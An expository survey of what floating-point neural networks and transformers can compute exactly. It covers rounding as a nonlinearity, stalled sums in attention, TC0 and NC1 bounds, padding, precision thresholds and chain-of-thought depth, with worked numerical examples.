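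This first theorem limits the size of the inputs to avoid overflow. The limit is about 6.6 × 10³⁵ in bfloat16, which is harmless, but just under 16 in float16. Within the limit, the target can be any function, including one with jumps, whereas the classical approximation theorems require continuous targets.

### Which activation functions work

Hwang and colleagues replaced ReLU with a set of conditions on the activation function. It must output exactly 0 for some input and a number of moderate size (between about 0.002 and 1.24 in bfloat16) for another, with values in between for the inputs in between. It must also have a threshold between two neighbouring floating-point numbers, and the outputs for inputs below the threshold must all be smaller, or all be larger, than every output for inputs above it. The function may not rise or fall too steeply away from the threshold.

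ReLU meets all three conditions, with 0 and 1 as the two inputs and a threshold near ½. So do GELU, sigmoid, tanh and several other common functions, if the software returns the correctly rounded value. With any of these functions, a network can compute the rounded value of any target function exactly, for inputs between −1 and 1.

The theorem also covers a stronger property involving interval analysis, which bounds a network's outputs over a range of inputs by passing a lower and an upper limit through each operation in turn. The limits are usually too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, the method puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the true value is always 0. Hwang and colleagues proved that for every rounded target there is a network for which interval analysis gives the target's exact minimum and maximum over every box of inputs. In exact arithmetic this is impossible even for some simple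 piecewise linear functions.

An activation function can also be universal in exact arithmetic but useless on a computer. Suppose it changes only beyond the largest number that a floating-point format can store. Large weights can reach that part of the function in exact arithmetic, but in the format its output is the same for every finite input.

### Any order of addition, and the cosine

These theorems assume that the computer adds from left to right and rounds the values of activation functions correctly. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumptions. Real chips add in other orders, and mathematical libraries return slightly inaccurate values.

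In May 2026, Park and colleagues removed both assumptions. For any fixed order of addition, four affine maps are enough to represent every function on a wide range of inputs, which for ReLU in float16 runs from −16,384 to 16,384. In formats with at least 7 stored significand bits, the theorem still holds if the computed activation function is wrong by up to ten times the gap between neighbouring numbers on inputs from 0 to 8. Common libraries usually stay within one gap. However, the network may depend on the order of addition, so the theorem doesn't cover a server that changes the order from one run to the next.

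The same work shows that if the first layer gives two inputs the same output whatever its weights, no later layer can separate them. With cosine as the activation function, this happens to 0 and the smallest positive floating-point number.

In bfloat16, a cosine network that must accept inputs up to 1,024 cannot represent any function that has different values at 0 and 2⁻¹³³, the smallest positive number. Each first-layer weight must be below 2¹¹⁸ in size, because otherwise its product with 1,024 overflows and the cosine returns "not a number". The weight's product with 2⁻¹³³ is therefore below 2⁻¹⁵ in size. Adding such a small number to the layer's fixed term b changes the result only if b is at most 2⁻⁷ in size. In that case, the cosine is at least 0.99996 for both inputs, which rounds to 1. If b is larger, both inputs give the same sum and therefore the same cosine.

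Hardly any application needs to distinguish 0 from 2⁻¹³³, so the counterexample rarely matters in practice. But it shows that requiring a non-polynomial activation function is no longer the right condition once rounding is included. The functions 1 + x² and cosh x fail for the same reason.

Park, Park and Hwang (2026) proved in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* that a network can exactly produce any required outputs together with almost any required gradients. The gradient describes how the output changes as the input changes, and software computes it by multiplying the slopes of the layers, from last to first, rounding at each step. A network could therefore give correct answers everywhere while its computed gradient is 0 everywhere, which is impossible in exact arithmetic unless the answers never change. The theorem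 covers gradients with respect to the input, not the gradients with respect to the weights that training uses.

### Rounding as an activation function

In exact arithmetic, a stack of affine maps is equivalent to a single affine map, so it cannot compute exclusive-or. In bfloat16, two affine maps can compute it without an activation function. The first computes x + y and u = (x + y) + 256, and the second computes ((x + y) − u) + 256.

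| x + y | u after rounding | (x + y) − u | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | −256 | 0 |
| 1 | 256 | −255 | 1 |
| 2 | 258 | −256 | 0 |

If the sums were exact, u would be 257 in the middle row, and the output would be 0 in all three rows. Rounding drops the 1, and the second layer recovers it.

Rounding can also produce a sharp threshold. Take the affine map that divides a number by 4 and adds 151, and apply it again and again. In exact arithmetic every starting point moves towards 201⅓. In bfloat16, the numbers between 128 and 256 are whole, so the sequence has to stop at a whole number:

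- From 128 it goes to 183, 197, 200 and 201, and stays there, because 201/4 + 151 = 201.25 rounds to 201.
- From 255 it goes to 215, 205 and 202, and stays there, because 202/4 + 151 = 201.5 is a tie, which goes to the even number.

After about 70 repetitions, every finite bfloat16 number up to 201 has become 201, and every larger one has become 202. Subtracting 201 then gives exactly 0 or 1. If the first layer adds 192 to the sum of two digits, sums up to 9 become at most 201 and sums of 10 or more become at least 202. This gives the carry layer without ReLU, and two repetitions are enough for sums between 0 and 18.

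Hwang and colleagues' proof uses a contraction of this kind. Rounding lets a network send all numbers on one side of a threshold to one value and all numbers on the other side to a neighbouring value. Their theorem therefore holds even when the activation function is the identity, which returns its input unchanged. The May 2026 result on arbitrary orders of addition also covers the identity.

### Why additions and multiplications are enough for any program that halts

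A network that can compute thresholds can look up any table. To test whether x equals a stored number z, it computes one step for "x is at least z" and one for "x is at most z". Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives a detector that is 1 if x equals z and 0 otherwise. For several inputs, the network adds one detector per input and applies another threshold, which outputs 1 only if every input matches. If there are very many inputs, it has to add the detectors in groups, because rounding eventually stops a long sum of ones from growing. Finally, it multiplies the detector for each table entry by that entry's stored answer and adds the products.

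A program that takes three finite bfloat16 numbers and always halts has 65,279³ possible inputs, about 280 trillion. Even if it uses loops and branches, it returns one answer for each input, so a finite table can describe its behaviour. A fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, using constants but no branches or loops, can reproduce that table. Hwang and colleagues proved this for every floating-point format in their class and for any fixed number of finite inputs.

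The inputs must be finite because an infinity never turns back into a finite number through addition or multiplication. More importantly, the theorem replaces running time with size, so a short program that runs for a minute may become a list of trillions of operations. Building that list requires the answer to every input, so someone first has to run the original program on all 280 trillion inputs.

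### A linear network that learned to read digits

Seven years before the first of these theorems, OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), by Jakob Foerster, described an experiment that used the nonlinearity of rounding. A network with three affine maps and no activation function classified images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection.

Foerster used the float32 numbers near 0, and the network divided its intermediate values by 2¹²⁵ to bring them into this range. The smallest positive float32 number at full precision is m = 2⁻¹²⁶, and TensorFlow replaced most results closer to 0 than that with 0. The exact sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m is 1.9m. Adding the first two numbers first gives 0.9m, which becomes 0, so the total is m. Adding the last two first gives −0.6m, which also becomes 0, so the total is 2.5m.

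Training by backpropagation gave 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on new ones. Backpropagation differentiates the formulas for exact affine maps, so its gradients leave out the rounding. Foerster then trained the same network with evolution strategies, which estimate the direction of improvement without differentiating the formulas. Accuracy rose to over 99% on the training images and 96.7% on new ones.

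The experiment shows that training can find weights that exploit rounding, but it depended on a software setting that turns off the extra small numbers float32 allows below 2⁻¹²⁶. With them switched on, the gap around 0 shrinks by a factor of about eight million.

### Transformers: when long sums stop growing

Attention in a transformer adds up contributions from many positions, and rounding can stop a long sum from growing, a problem that feed-forward networks of fixed size can avoid. This is why the bfloat16 counter gets stuck at 256. Other step sizes get stuck later. With steps of 1.0078125, the next bfloat16 number above 1, each addition from 256 onward rounds up to a full step of 2, and the total stops at 512 after 383 additions.

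*On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that a left-to-right sum of equal numbers, starting from 0, stops changing after at most 3·2ᵖ − 1 terms, whatever the number, where p is the number of stored significand bits. For bfloat16, this limit is 383 terms.

Two theorems cover order-independent functions, those for which shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way. In exact arithmetic, transformers without position vectors can approximate the continuous ones at any input length. In floating-point arithmetic, these transformers can represent all order-independent functions exactly up to length 6·2ᵖ − 2, but cannot represent all of them from length 9·2ᵖ on. The theorems don't settle the lengths in between.

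| Format | p | All order-independent functions up to length | Not all from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 50,331,646 | 75,497,472 |
| float16 | 10 | 6,142 | 9,216 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 766 | 1,152 |
| E4M3 | 3 | 46 | 72 |
| E5M2 | 2 | 22 | 36 |

The positive result relies on counting how often each vector occurs in the input, because the output of an order-independent function at a position depends only on those counts and the vector there. Attention can keep a separate total for each possible vector and add 1.0078125 to it each time the vector occurs. In bfloat16, the totals for 0 to 382 occurrences are all different, but from 383 occurrences on, the total stays the same. If only one total has reached this limit, the network can still compute that count by subtracting the others from the fixed input length. If two totals have reached it in a text of 766 tokens, both counts must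 be 383. With 767 tokens, the counts could be 383 and 384 in either order, so this method fails.

For the negative result, take one text with 384 copies of A followed by 768 copies of B, and another with 383 copies of A followed by 769 of B. As attention adds up the contributions of the A's, the total stalls at the same value in both texts. Adding the B's moves the total to a new value, where it stalls again after at most 768 additions, so each sum is the same for both texts. After any number of layers, the two texts give identical outputs at every position except the one where they differ. So no such transformer can compute, at the first position, whether the number of A's is even.

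### What depends on the assumptions

The impossibility result assumes that the hardware adds numbers from left to right. If it adds them in pairs instead, 1,024 ones become 512 twos, then 256 fours, and finally 1,024, with no rounding. The proof based on stalled sums then doesn't apply, although large counts still cause rounding because bfloat16 holds only multiples of 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. In float32, which many chips use for such sums, a counter that adds 1 stalls only at 16,777,216. The figures of 766 and 1,152 therefore apply to a stated model of bfloat16 arithmetic and aren't necessarily the lengths at which a commercial model fails.

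The theorems also leave out position vectors and let every position draw on all others, while a model that writes text draws only on earlier positions. Without position vectors, a transformer using exact arithmetic cannot detect the order of its inputs. Floating-point addition from left to right reveals part of the order, because the rounded total depends on the order of the terms. Only swapping the first two numbers never changes the total, because a + b and b + a round the same way. Park and colleagues proved that, if all input vectors are different, floating-point transformers without position vectors can represent every function whose output stays the same when the first two inputs are swapped. Such a network can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", but not from "bites dog man", which only swaps the first two words.

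Adding position vectors can erase differences between inputs, because adding any nonzero number in floating-point arithmetic rounds some pair of different inputs to the same result. If the position contributes 256 in bfloat16, for example, entries of 0 and 1 both become 256. Some functions over all floating-point inputs therefore cannot be computed at any length. This matters less for a language model, because its vocabulary is a short list of vectors and training can keep them apart.

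Putting the position in a separate entry avoids the loss. All input vectors are then different, even when tokens repeat, and the transformer can represent every function of the sequence. The length limits in the table no longer apply if the format has enough distinct values to label the positions. The network may still differ for each length, and its width grows with the number of possible input vectors.

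### Different texts, same vector

Rounding can erase a difference between two texts through averaging as well as through stalled sums. Suppose attention gives equal weight to all n positions and one token changes from 0 to 1, which raises the average by 1/n. In bfloat16, if the layer adds this average to an entry that equals 1, the change is kept at n = 255 but lost at n = 256, because 1 + 1/256 is a tie that rounds to 1.

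Barbero and colleagues proved a general version in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024). Under certain conditions, the final-position vectors of two different sequences come arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. In any fixed format, the difference eventually falls below the gap between neighbouring numbers, and the model must then continue both texts in the same way. They also measured this collapse in the internal vectors of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. The conditions exclude attention that concentrates on the changed token, which preserves the difference at any length.

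*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) relates the effect to the direction of reading. When a model generates text, the last position draws on the most tokens, so the crowding is worst there. The model predicts each new token from that position alone, so the problem affects every token it generates. Many theories about inputs of unlimited length avoid the collapse by assuming that numerical precision grows logarithmically with input length.

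### What an exact table costs

The theorems guarantee that some network represents each function, and a counting argument shows how large that network must be. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores N = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which have 2ᴺ possible settings. If the program around the weights is fixed, each setting computes one function, so the model can compute at most 2ᴺ different functions.

A yes/no question about k input bits has 2ᵏ possible inputs, and a function can answer yes or no for each, so there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ such functions. The model can cover all of them only if N is at least 2ᵏ. Since 2⁴³ is about 8.8 × 10¹² and 2⁴⁴ is about 1.76 × 10¹³, k can be at most 43. The model can compute at most one in 2 to the power 1.59 × 10¹² of the functions of 44 bits.

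With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 43 bits can encode any text of two tokens but not every text of three. There are 2.5 billion two-token texts, and an arbitrary yes/no table for them would fit easily in the model's weights. There are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token texts, about eight times the number of bits in the model. Storing the weights in float32 instead doubles the number of bits, which raises the limit by one input bit. More computation doesn't raise the limit, because a model that runs for longer with the same weights still computes only one function.

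Known constructions stay well below the upper limit given by counting. The 2024 ReLU network needs about (20k + 5)·2ᵏ weights to handle all inputs of k bits, so a trillion weights are enough for inputs of up to 30 bits. *On Minimum Depth and Width of Floating-Point Neural Networks* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) shows that rounding can force a network to be larger than exact arithmetic would require. How much larger depends on which numbers the network must accept.

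Beyond the limit, a model can be right on every input only if the function can be described in fewer bits than its table. Multiplication is such a function. A trillion 16-bit weights can't store even one yes/no answer for each of the 10¹⁴ pairs of numbers with up to seven digits. But every digit of the product follows from the same short procedure of multiplying, adding and carrying, so the weights need to encode only that procedure.

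## What one pass through a fixed number of layers can compute

The procedure for long multiplication is short enough to store in a model's weights, but the model must also carry it out. A transformer with 60 layers runs 60 rounds of attention on a question of ten tokens, and it runs the same 60 rounds on a question of a hundred thousand. To study this, complexity theorists fix the network and let the input length n grow without limit. They ask which yes/no questions some fixed transformer answers correctly, at every length, in one forward pass. (A question with a longer answer splits into several yes/no questions, one for each binary digit of the answer.)

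For any one input length, a large enough network can store a table of all the answers, but no fixed network can store the tables for all lengths. To handle every length, a network needs one method that finishes within its fixed number of layers.

### Circuits and their depth

A circuit consists of gates joined by wires that carry 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how long the computation takes if any number of gates can work at once. Each circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so handling inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one per length. Theorists usually require that a simple rule generate the whole family, because otherwise each length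 could have its own unrelated method.

AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, where AND and OR gates may read any number of inputs. Testing whether two strings of bits are equal is in AC0. For each position, a few gates compute (x AND y) OR (NOT x AND NOT y), which is 1 if the two bits agree. One large AND gate then checks that every position agrees. The circuit has depth 4 regardless of the length of the strings.

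TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser showed in 1984 that AC0 circuits cannot compute majorities. Adding constant inputs turns a majority gate into a test for "at least k". With five real inputs and two extra inputs fixed at 1, for example, the gate outputs 1 if at least two of the real inputs are 1. Such tests can determine whether the number of 1s is odd. For four inputs, the condition is "at least 1 but not 2, or at least 3 but not 4". A circuit for n inputs needs about n tests, but its depth stays the same.

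NC1 circuits use gates with only two inputs, and their depth grows with the logarithm of n. An NC1 circuit can find out whether the number of 1s among 1,024 digits is odd by combining the digits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on for ten rounds. Doubling the input adds one round. NC1 contains TC0, and most theorists believe it is larger.

### Turning a transformer into a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, replace each component of a transformer with a small circuit and wire the circuits together. They assume logarithmic precision, so each number has about log₂ n bits, or a fixed multiple of that, where n is the input length.

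Most steps of a forward pass involve only a few numbers, such as multiplying a query entry by a key entry, raising e to a power, or applying ReLU. If n is the number of tokens, two numbers of log₂ n bits have only n² possible pairs of values. A circuit can therefore store the operation as a table, with one AND gate to recognize each pair and OR gates to collect the answers. For a million tokens, that takes about 10¹² gates per operation, which is impractical but polynomial in n.

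Only the sums inside attention involve all n positions. Adding n numbers requires counting the 1s in each binary column, which majority gates can do in fixed depth. If the circuit for one layer has depth D, the circuit for L layers has depth L × D, whatever the length of the input. So every yes/no question that such a transformer answers is in TC0.

The result does not depend much on the assumption about precision. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) reviews such bounds for different kinds of attention, and *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extends them to much higher precision. The problems still lie in TC0 when the number of bits per number grows as any fixed power of the text length n, such as n², which is a million bits for a text of 1,000 tokens.

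Chiang also proved a version for transformers that compute with exact real numbers. Suppose such a transformer answers "yes" when its output is above 0 and "no" when it is below. If the output always stays at least 2^(−q(n)) away from 0, where q is some polynomial, the problem it solves is in TC0.

| Kind of attention | Precision | The problems lie in |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Fixed number of bits, every operation rounded | AC0 |
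| Softmax | Bits grow with log n | TC0 |
| Softmax | Bits grow as a power of n | TC0 |
| Equal weight on all positions that share the top score | Exact fractions | TC0 |
| All weight on one position | Exact fractions | AC0 |

Float32 has 24 significant binary digits, including the leading 1, and counting a million tokens takes about 20. Logarithmic precision therefore describes float32 sums reasonably well for any text that people give to a language model today. It describes bfloat16 less well, because a bfloat16 counter that adds 1 at a time stalls at 256.

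### What a fixed number of digits changes

With a fixed number of bits, long sums stall, as the section on rounding describes. Stalling alone doesn't put the model in AC0, because a rounded sum might still alternate between two values and so track whether a count is odd or even. This can't happen if the computer adds from left to right, because rounding preserves order. If one running total is at most another, that remains true after the computer adds the same number to both and rounds. Repeating the same block of terms therefore moves the total in one direction until it settles. Circuits of fixed depth can compute such a sum without majority gates, which puts the model in AC0. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) credits this theorem to London and Kanade, who proved it in 2025 for models that round after every operation.

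Other theorists round everything except the sums inside attention, which they treat as exact until the last step. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, found that models of this kind cannot recognize texts made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, such as 000111.

This limit comes from the position vectors. With a fixed number of bits there are only finitely many of them, and in this model they repeat after some period. In a long enough text, some 0 in the first half and some 1 in the second half are a whole number of periods apart, so they have the same position vector. Swapping them leaves the collection of input vectors unchanged. If every position can read every other and the sums are exact, the model must give the same answer for both texts, even though the 0s in the new text no longer all come before the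 1s. The problem is easy for circuits because each input length has its own circuit. The circuit for length 6, for example, can check that the first three digits are 0 and the last three are 1.

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell, 2025) studies fixed-precision transformers that use softmax attention, let each position read only earlier ones and have no position vectors. It shows that they can express exactly those conditions that combine facts about single tokens using AND, OR, NOT and "at some earlier position". For example, they can express "there is a b, and an a somewhere before it", but not "there is an a directly followed by b" if the text may also contain other letters.

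The same class can be described with machines that read a text once, from left to right, and remember only which of finitely many states they are in. Li and Cotterell's transformers recognize what such machines can recognize without ever returning to a state they have left. A machine that looks for "ab" must go back to its starting state whenever it reads "ac", so this problem is outside the class. In Li and Cotterell's experiments, trained transformers generalized reliably to longer texts on problems inside the class and consistently failed to do so on problems outside it. Real models have position vectors, so this exact limit doesn't apply to them.

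### A threshold of one bit

These classes are too coarse to show whether eight-bit numbers are better than seven-bit ones. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) answers that question for one task, deciding whether two strings of 2p − 1 binary digits are equal. Some one-layer transformer can do this with p-bit fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced, unlike floating-point numbers, but none can do it with p − 1 bits. For strings of 15 digits, the minimum is therefore eight bits.

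Softmax attention divides one sum by another. The successful network uses the numerator to check the first halves of the strings and the denominator to check the second halves.

The impossibility proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to solve a problem together. In outline, one person holds the first string and another holds the second. The first person adds up their string's contributions to both sums and sends the two totals to the second. If the totals are seven-bit numbers, the message has 14 bits and can take 16,384 values, but there are 32,768 possible strings. At least two strings must therefore produce the same message, and the second person cannot tell which of them to compare with their own.

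Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that the theorem explains why models lose accuracy when they are quantized, meaning run with fewer bits per number after training. Their example is BERT-base, a small language model whose average score on a set of language tasks fell from 84.06% to 79.61% when its internal values were reduced to eight bits. This explanation goes well beyond what the theorem proves. The language tasks don't test whether two strings are identical, and rounding weights trained at high precision to eight bits may reduce accuracy even if other eight-bit weights would do as well as the originals. The theorem also covers only one layer, with an input encoding chosen to suit the task, and its floating-point version is only nearly tight for softmax. Chakrabarti and colleagues regard even two-layer transformers as far beyond current proof techniques. Since testing equality is in AC0,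 a transformer with more layers or longer vectors can do it with very few bits.

### How much of TC0 a transformer reaches

The simulation shows that transformers can solve only problems in TC0, but not that they can solve all of them. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0 if the length of their vectors may grow as a power of n. Under the same condition, transformers with constant precision can solve every problem in AC0.

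Extra tokens can replace the longer vectors. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) considers transformers that receive up to n^k blank tokens after the question, where k is fixed. With attention that puts equal weight on all top-scoring positions, these transformers solve exactly the problems in TC0.

In London and Kanade's construction for softmax attention, the blank tokens provide positions to represent the gates of a circuit and the wires that lead into them. Each gate's position attends to the positions of its wires, counts how many carry a 1 and compares the count with the gate's threshold. Every layer of gates therefore takes a fixed number of transformer layers. The construction labels positions with vectors of log₂ N binary digits, where N is the padded length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) replaced these labels with points on a circle,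 which need only two numbers each, so the vectors no longer have to grow with N.

An ordinary model has neither the blank tokens nor the growing vectors. Each of its attention heads compares about n² pairs of positions in each layer, while a TC0 circuit may have n¹⁰ gates. Theorists therefore conjecture that an ordinary model cannot solve some problems in TC0. "Putting Transformer Theories to the Test" notes that the formal version of this conjecture assumes that larger TC0 circuits can solve more problems. If a problem is in TC0, that means only that the limit on depth does not prevent a model from solving it.

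### Arithmetic and counting need little depth

Chiang lists operations that TC0 circuits can perform on n-digit numbers: adding, multiplying, dividing or comparing two numbers, adding or multiplying n numbers, and finding the largest of n numbers. Several of these look sequential when people do them on paper.

Long multiplication writes one shifted copy of the first number for each digit of the second, then adds the copies. A circuit can write all the copies at once and add them in a fixed number of layers, however many copies there are. A trained model may still fail to multiply correctly. The section on training experiments covers a study by Guhao Feng and colleagues of how much precision multiplication requires.

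In long division each digit depends on the previous remainder, so there seems to be no way to do the steps side by side. William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Mix Barrington proved in 2002 that fixed depth is enough. A circuit can scale the divisor b so that it lies between ½ and 1 and use the series

1/b = 1 + (1 − b) + (1 − b)² + (1 − b)³ + …

For b = 0.75, the first four terms are 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.015625. They add up to 1.328125, while the exact value of 1/b is 1.333… Each further term divides the error by 4. Multiplying n numbers takes fixed depth, so a circuit can compute all the powers at the same time and then add them.

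Sorting is also in TC0. The circuit compares each item in a list with all the others and counts how many are smaller. That count is the item's place in the sorted list, counting from zero. Equal items keep their original order.

### Permutations and nested formulas

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first, and a text lists moves of two kinds. Move A shifts every cup one place to the right and brings the last cup to the front. Move B swaps the first two cups. The moves A, B, A, B take the ball from place 1 to 2, 1, 2 and back to 1. The moves A, A, B, B take it to 2 and then 3, where it stays because B only moves the first two cups. Both texts contain each move twice, so counting the moves isn't enough to find the ball.

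An NC1 circuit combines neighbouring moves in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. For example, A followed by B is a single rearrangement of the cups that leaves place 1 alone and sends 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 2. Combining this rearrangement with itself gives the effect of A, B, A, B, which also leaves place 1 alone. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,024 moves take ten rounds. Nobody knows how to do this with a number of rounds that stays fixed as the list grows.

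A network can take a shortcut with three cups. Every move of three cups is a rotation of the row, possibly followed by a swap of the cups in two fixed positions. Each swap reverses the direction of all later rotations. The network can count the swaps before each move, give the move's rotation a plus sign if the count is even and a minus sign if it is odd, and add up the rotations. That takes two rounds of counting, however many moves there are. A longer chain of such steps works for four cups.

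For five cups Barrington proved in 1989 that no shortcut exists unless TC0 = NC1. He found a way to write logical formulas as lists of moves. Let α send places 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1, and let β send 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1. Take two statements x and y, and make the following list:

1. If x is true, do α.
2. If y is true, do β.
3. If x is true, undo α.
4. If y is true, undo β.

If either statement is false, the remaining moves cancel and every cup returns to its place. If both are true, a ball at place 1 goes to 2, 1, 5 and finally 3. So the four moves together compute "x and y". When both are true, they again move all five cups in a single cycle, so the list can replace one move in a larger list built the same way. Each level of nesting makes the list four times as long, so a formula with log₂ n levels becomes a list of about n² moves. With four cups or fewer, enough nesting of this kind always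 leaves every cup in its place.

Evaluating a logical formula is as hard as tracking cups. Chiang's example is (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1), where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The left bracket is 0 and the right one is 1, so the formula is true. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating such formulas is NC1-complete, so a TC0 circuit for it would give TC0 circuits for everything in NC1. Checking only whether the brackets match is much easier, and transformers can do it.

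Barrington and colleagues showed in 1992 that every problem a machine with finitely many states can solve is either NC1-complete or solvable with AND, OR and NOT gates plus gates that count up to a fixed number and start again. Chiang points out that transformers that divide attention equally among the top-scoring positions can solve every problem in the second, easier group, given suitable position vectors.

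*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) gives mazes as another example. Allender and colleagues showed in 2009 that deciding whether two points in a maze are connected is at least as hard as every problem in NC1.

### Whether TC0 differs from NC1

All these impossibility results assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, which nobody has proved. Theorists believe it because no one has found fixed-depth circuits for the hard problems, but this is weak evidence, as the case of division shows. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might even equal P, the class of all problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. If so, a fixed number of layers with long enough vectors could solve all of them.

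The entry *TC0 wires* in an online list of open problems describes how close the known lower bounds are to proving TC0 ≠ NC1. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved that a majority-gate circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + 1/2.41ᵈ) wires to test whether the number of 1s among n inputs is odd. For depth 5 the exponent is 1.012, so with a million inputs the bound is only about 19% above one wire per input. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that proving bounds of this form for an NC1-complete problem, with every constant above 1 in place of 2.41, would prove TC0 ≠ NC1. Allender and Michal Koucký had earlier shown that it would be enough to prove that evaluating formulas takes at least n^1.01 wires at every fixed depth.

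The entry also describes an obstacle to proving that TC0 circuits cannot compute a function. If common cryptographic assumptions hold, these circuits can compute functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Many standard proofs that a function is hard would also provide an efficient test that distinguishes them, so those proofs cannot work for TC0.

The question was open in August 2026, and the AI systems that settled many problems in complexity theory that autumn did not resolve it. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results that OpenAI released in October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of which separates the two classes. On 24 November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, which means that certain polynomials need more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. According to theorist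 Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the proof doesn't supply a technique for separating the traditional classes, whose circuits work on 0s and 1s.

*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed another result from the same day inside an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. The result proves that circuits need at least n times a power of log n gates to decide whether all n items in a list are different. No one had proved that a problem of this kind needs a number of gates that grows faster than n. The result can't show that TC0 is small, though, because the problem is in AC0, since a circuit can compare all pairs of items at once.

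Experts disagree about how soon proofs of this type will come. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there are no good approaches to P versus NP, the best-known question in the field. A week earlier Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt near. Even that proof would leave the question about TC0 open, since both TC0 and NC1 lie inside P. (Two other results of the autumn, the refutation of the hypothesis that 3-SAT takes exponential time, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, and the proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, concern the speed of algorithms and not which functions a network can represent.)

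### Bounded inputs and deep models

A limit that applies as n grows forever may never matter in practice, because real texts have a maximum length and real models have dozens of layers. It doesn't matter for the cups, because a transformer can combine moves the way the NC1 circuit does, doubling the number of moves covered with each layer. After the first layer, each position holds the combined effect of the last two moves. In the next layer, it attends to the position two places back, fetches the effect stored there and combines it with its own, which gives the effect of the last four moves. Five cups have 120 arrangements, so the feed-forward part needs a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs. Ten layers cover 1,024 moves, and 20 layers cover about a million.

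Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023) that this works for every machine with finitely many states, using a number of layers proportional to log n. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* also shows that models that run the same layers about log n times, when given blank tokens, solve exactly the problems in TC1, the class of problems solvable by majority-gate circuits whose depth grows with log n. TC1 contains NC1, so these models can evaluate formulas.

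A model can also solve mazes by setting aside one blank token for each pair of points. It first marks the pairs that are directly connected. In each round, it then marks a pair if some third point connects to both, which doubles the length of the paths it has covered. A maze with 1,000 points takes only ten rounds but about a million tokens, so the number of tokens is a greater obstacle here than the number of layers.

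If a 60-layer model gets the cups' positions wrong after 50 moves, the gap between TC0 and NC1 does not explain the error, because the doubling method needs only six layers. The model may not have learned that method in training, or it may use most of its layers for other things.

Depth limits a model on problems with no known doubling method, such as following a program with a large memory in which every step depends on the previous step's result. A machine with five cups has 120 possible states, so a table can describe the combined effect of several moves. A program with 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, too many for such a table to fit in the model. Every known general method needs roughly a fixed number of layers per step, so a 60-layer model would run out of layers after some tens of steps unless it wrote down intermediate results and read them back in later passes.

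## What writing out intermediate steps adds

If a 60-layer model writes 1,000 tokens before answering, it computes each one in a full pass through its layers that can use everything written so far. The longest chain of dependent layers grows from 60 to about 60,000, with the same weights. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this length the model's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the number of tokens written.

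### A running parity

A machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can determine whether the number of 1s in 1101 is odd. It starts in "even", reads the digits from left to right, and switches state only when it reads a 1. A transformer can imitate this machine by writing down the state after each digit.

| Pass | Last state written | Digit looked up | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | even | 1 | odd |
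| 2 | odd | 1 | even |
| 3 | even | 0 | even |
| 4 | even | 1 | odd |

The model's latest token is the previous state, so the model already has it at the last position. Attention fetches the next digit. If "even" is 0 and "odd" is 1, the new state is the exclusive-or of the previous state and the digit, which two ReLUs can compute.

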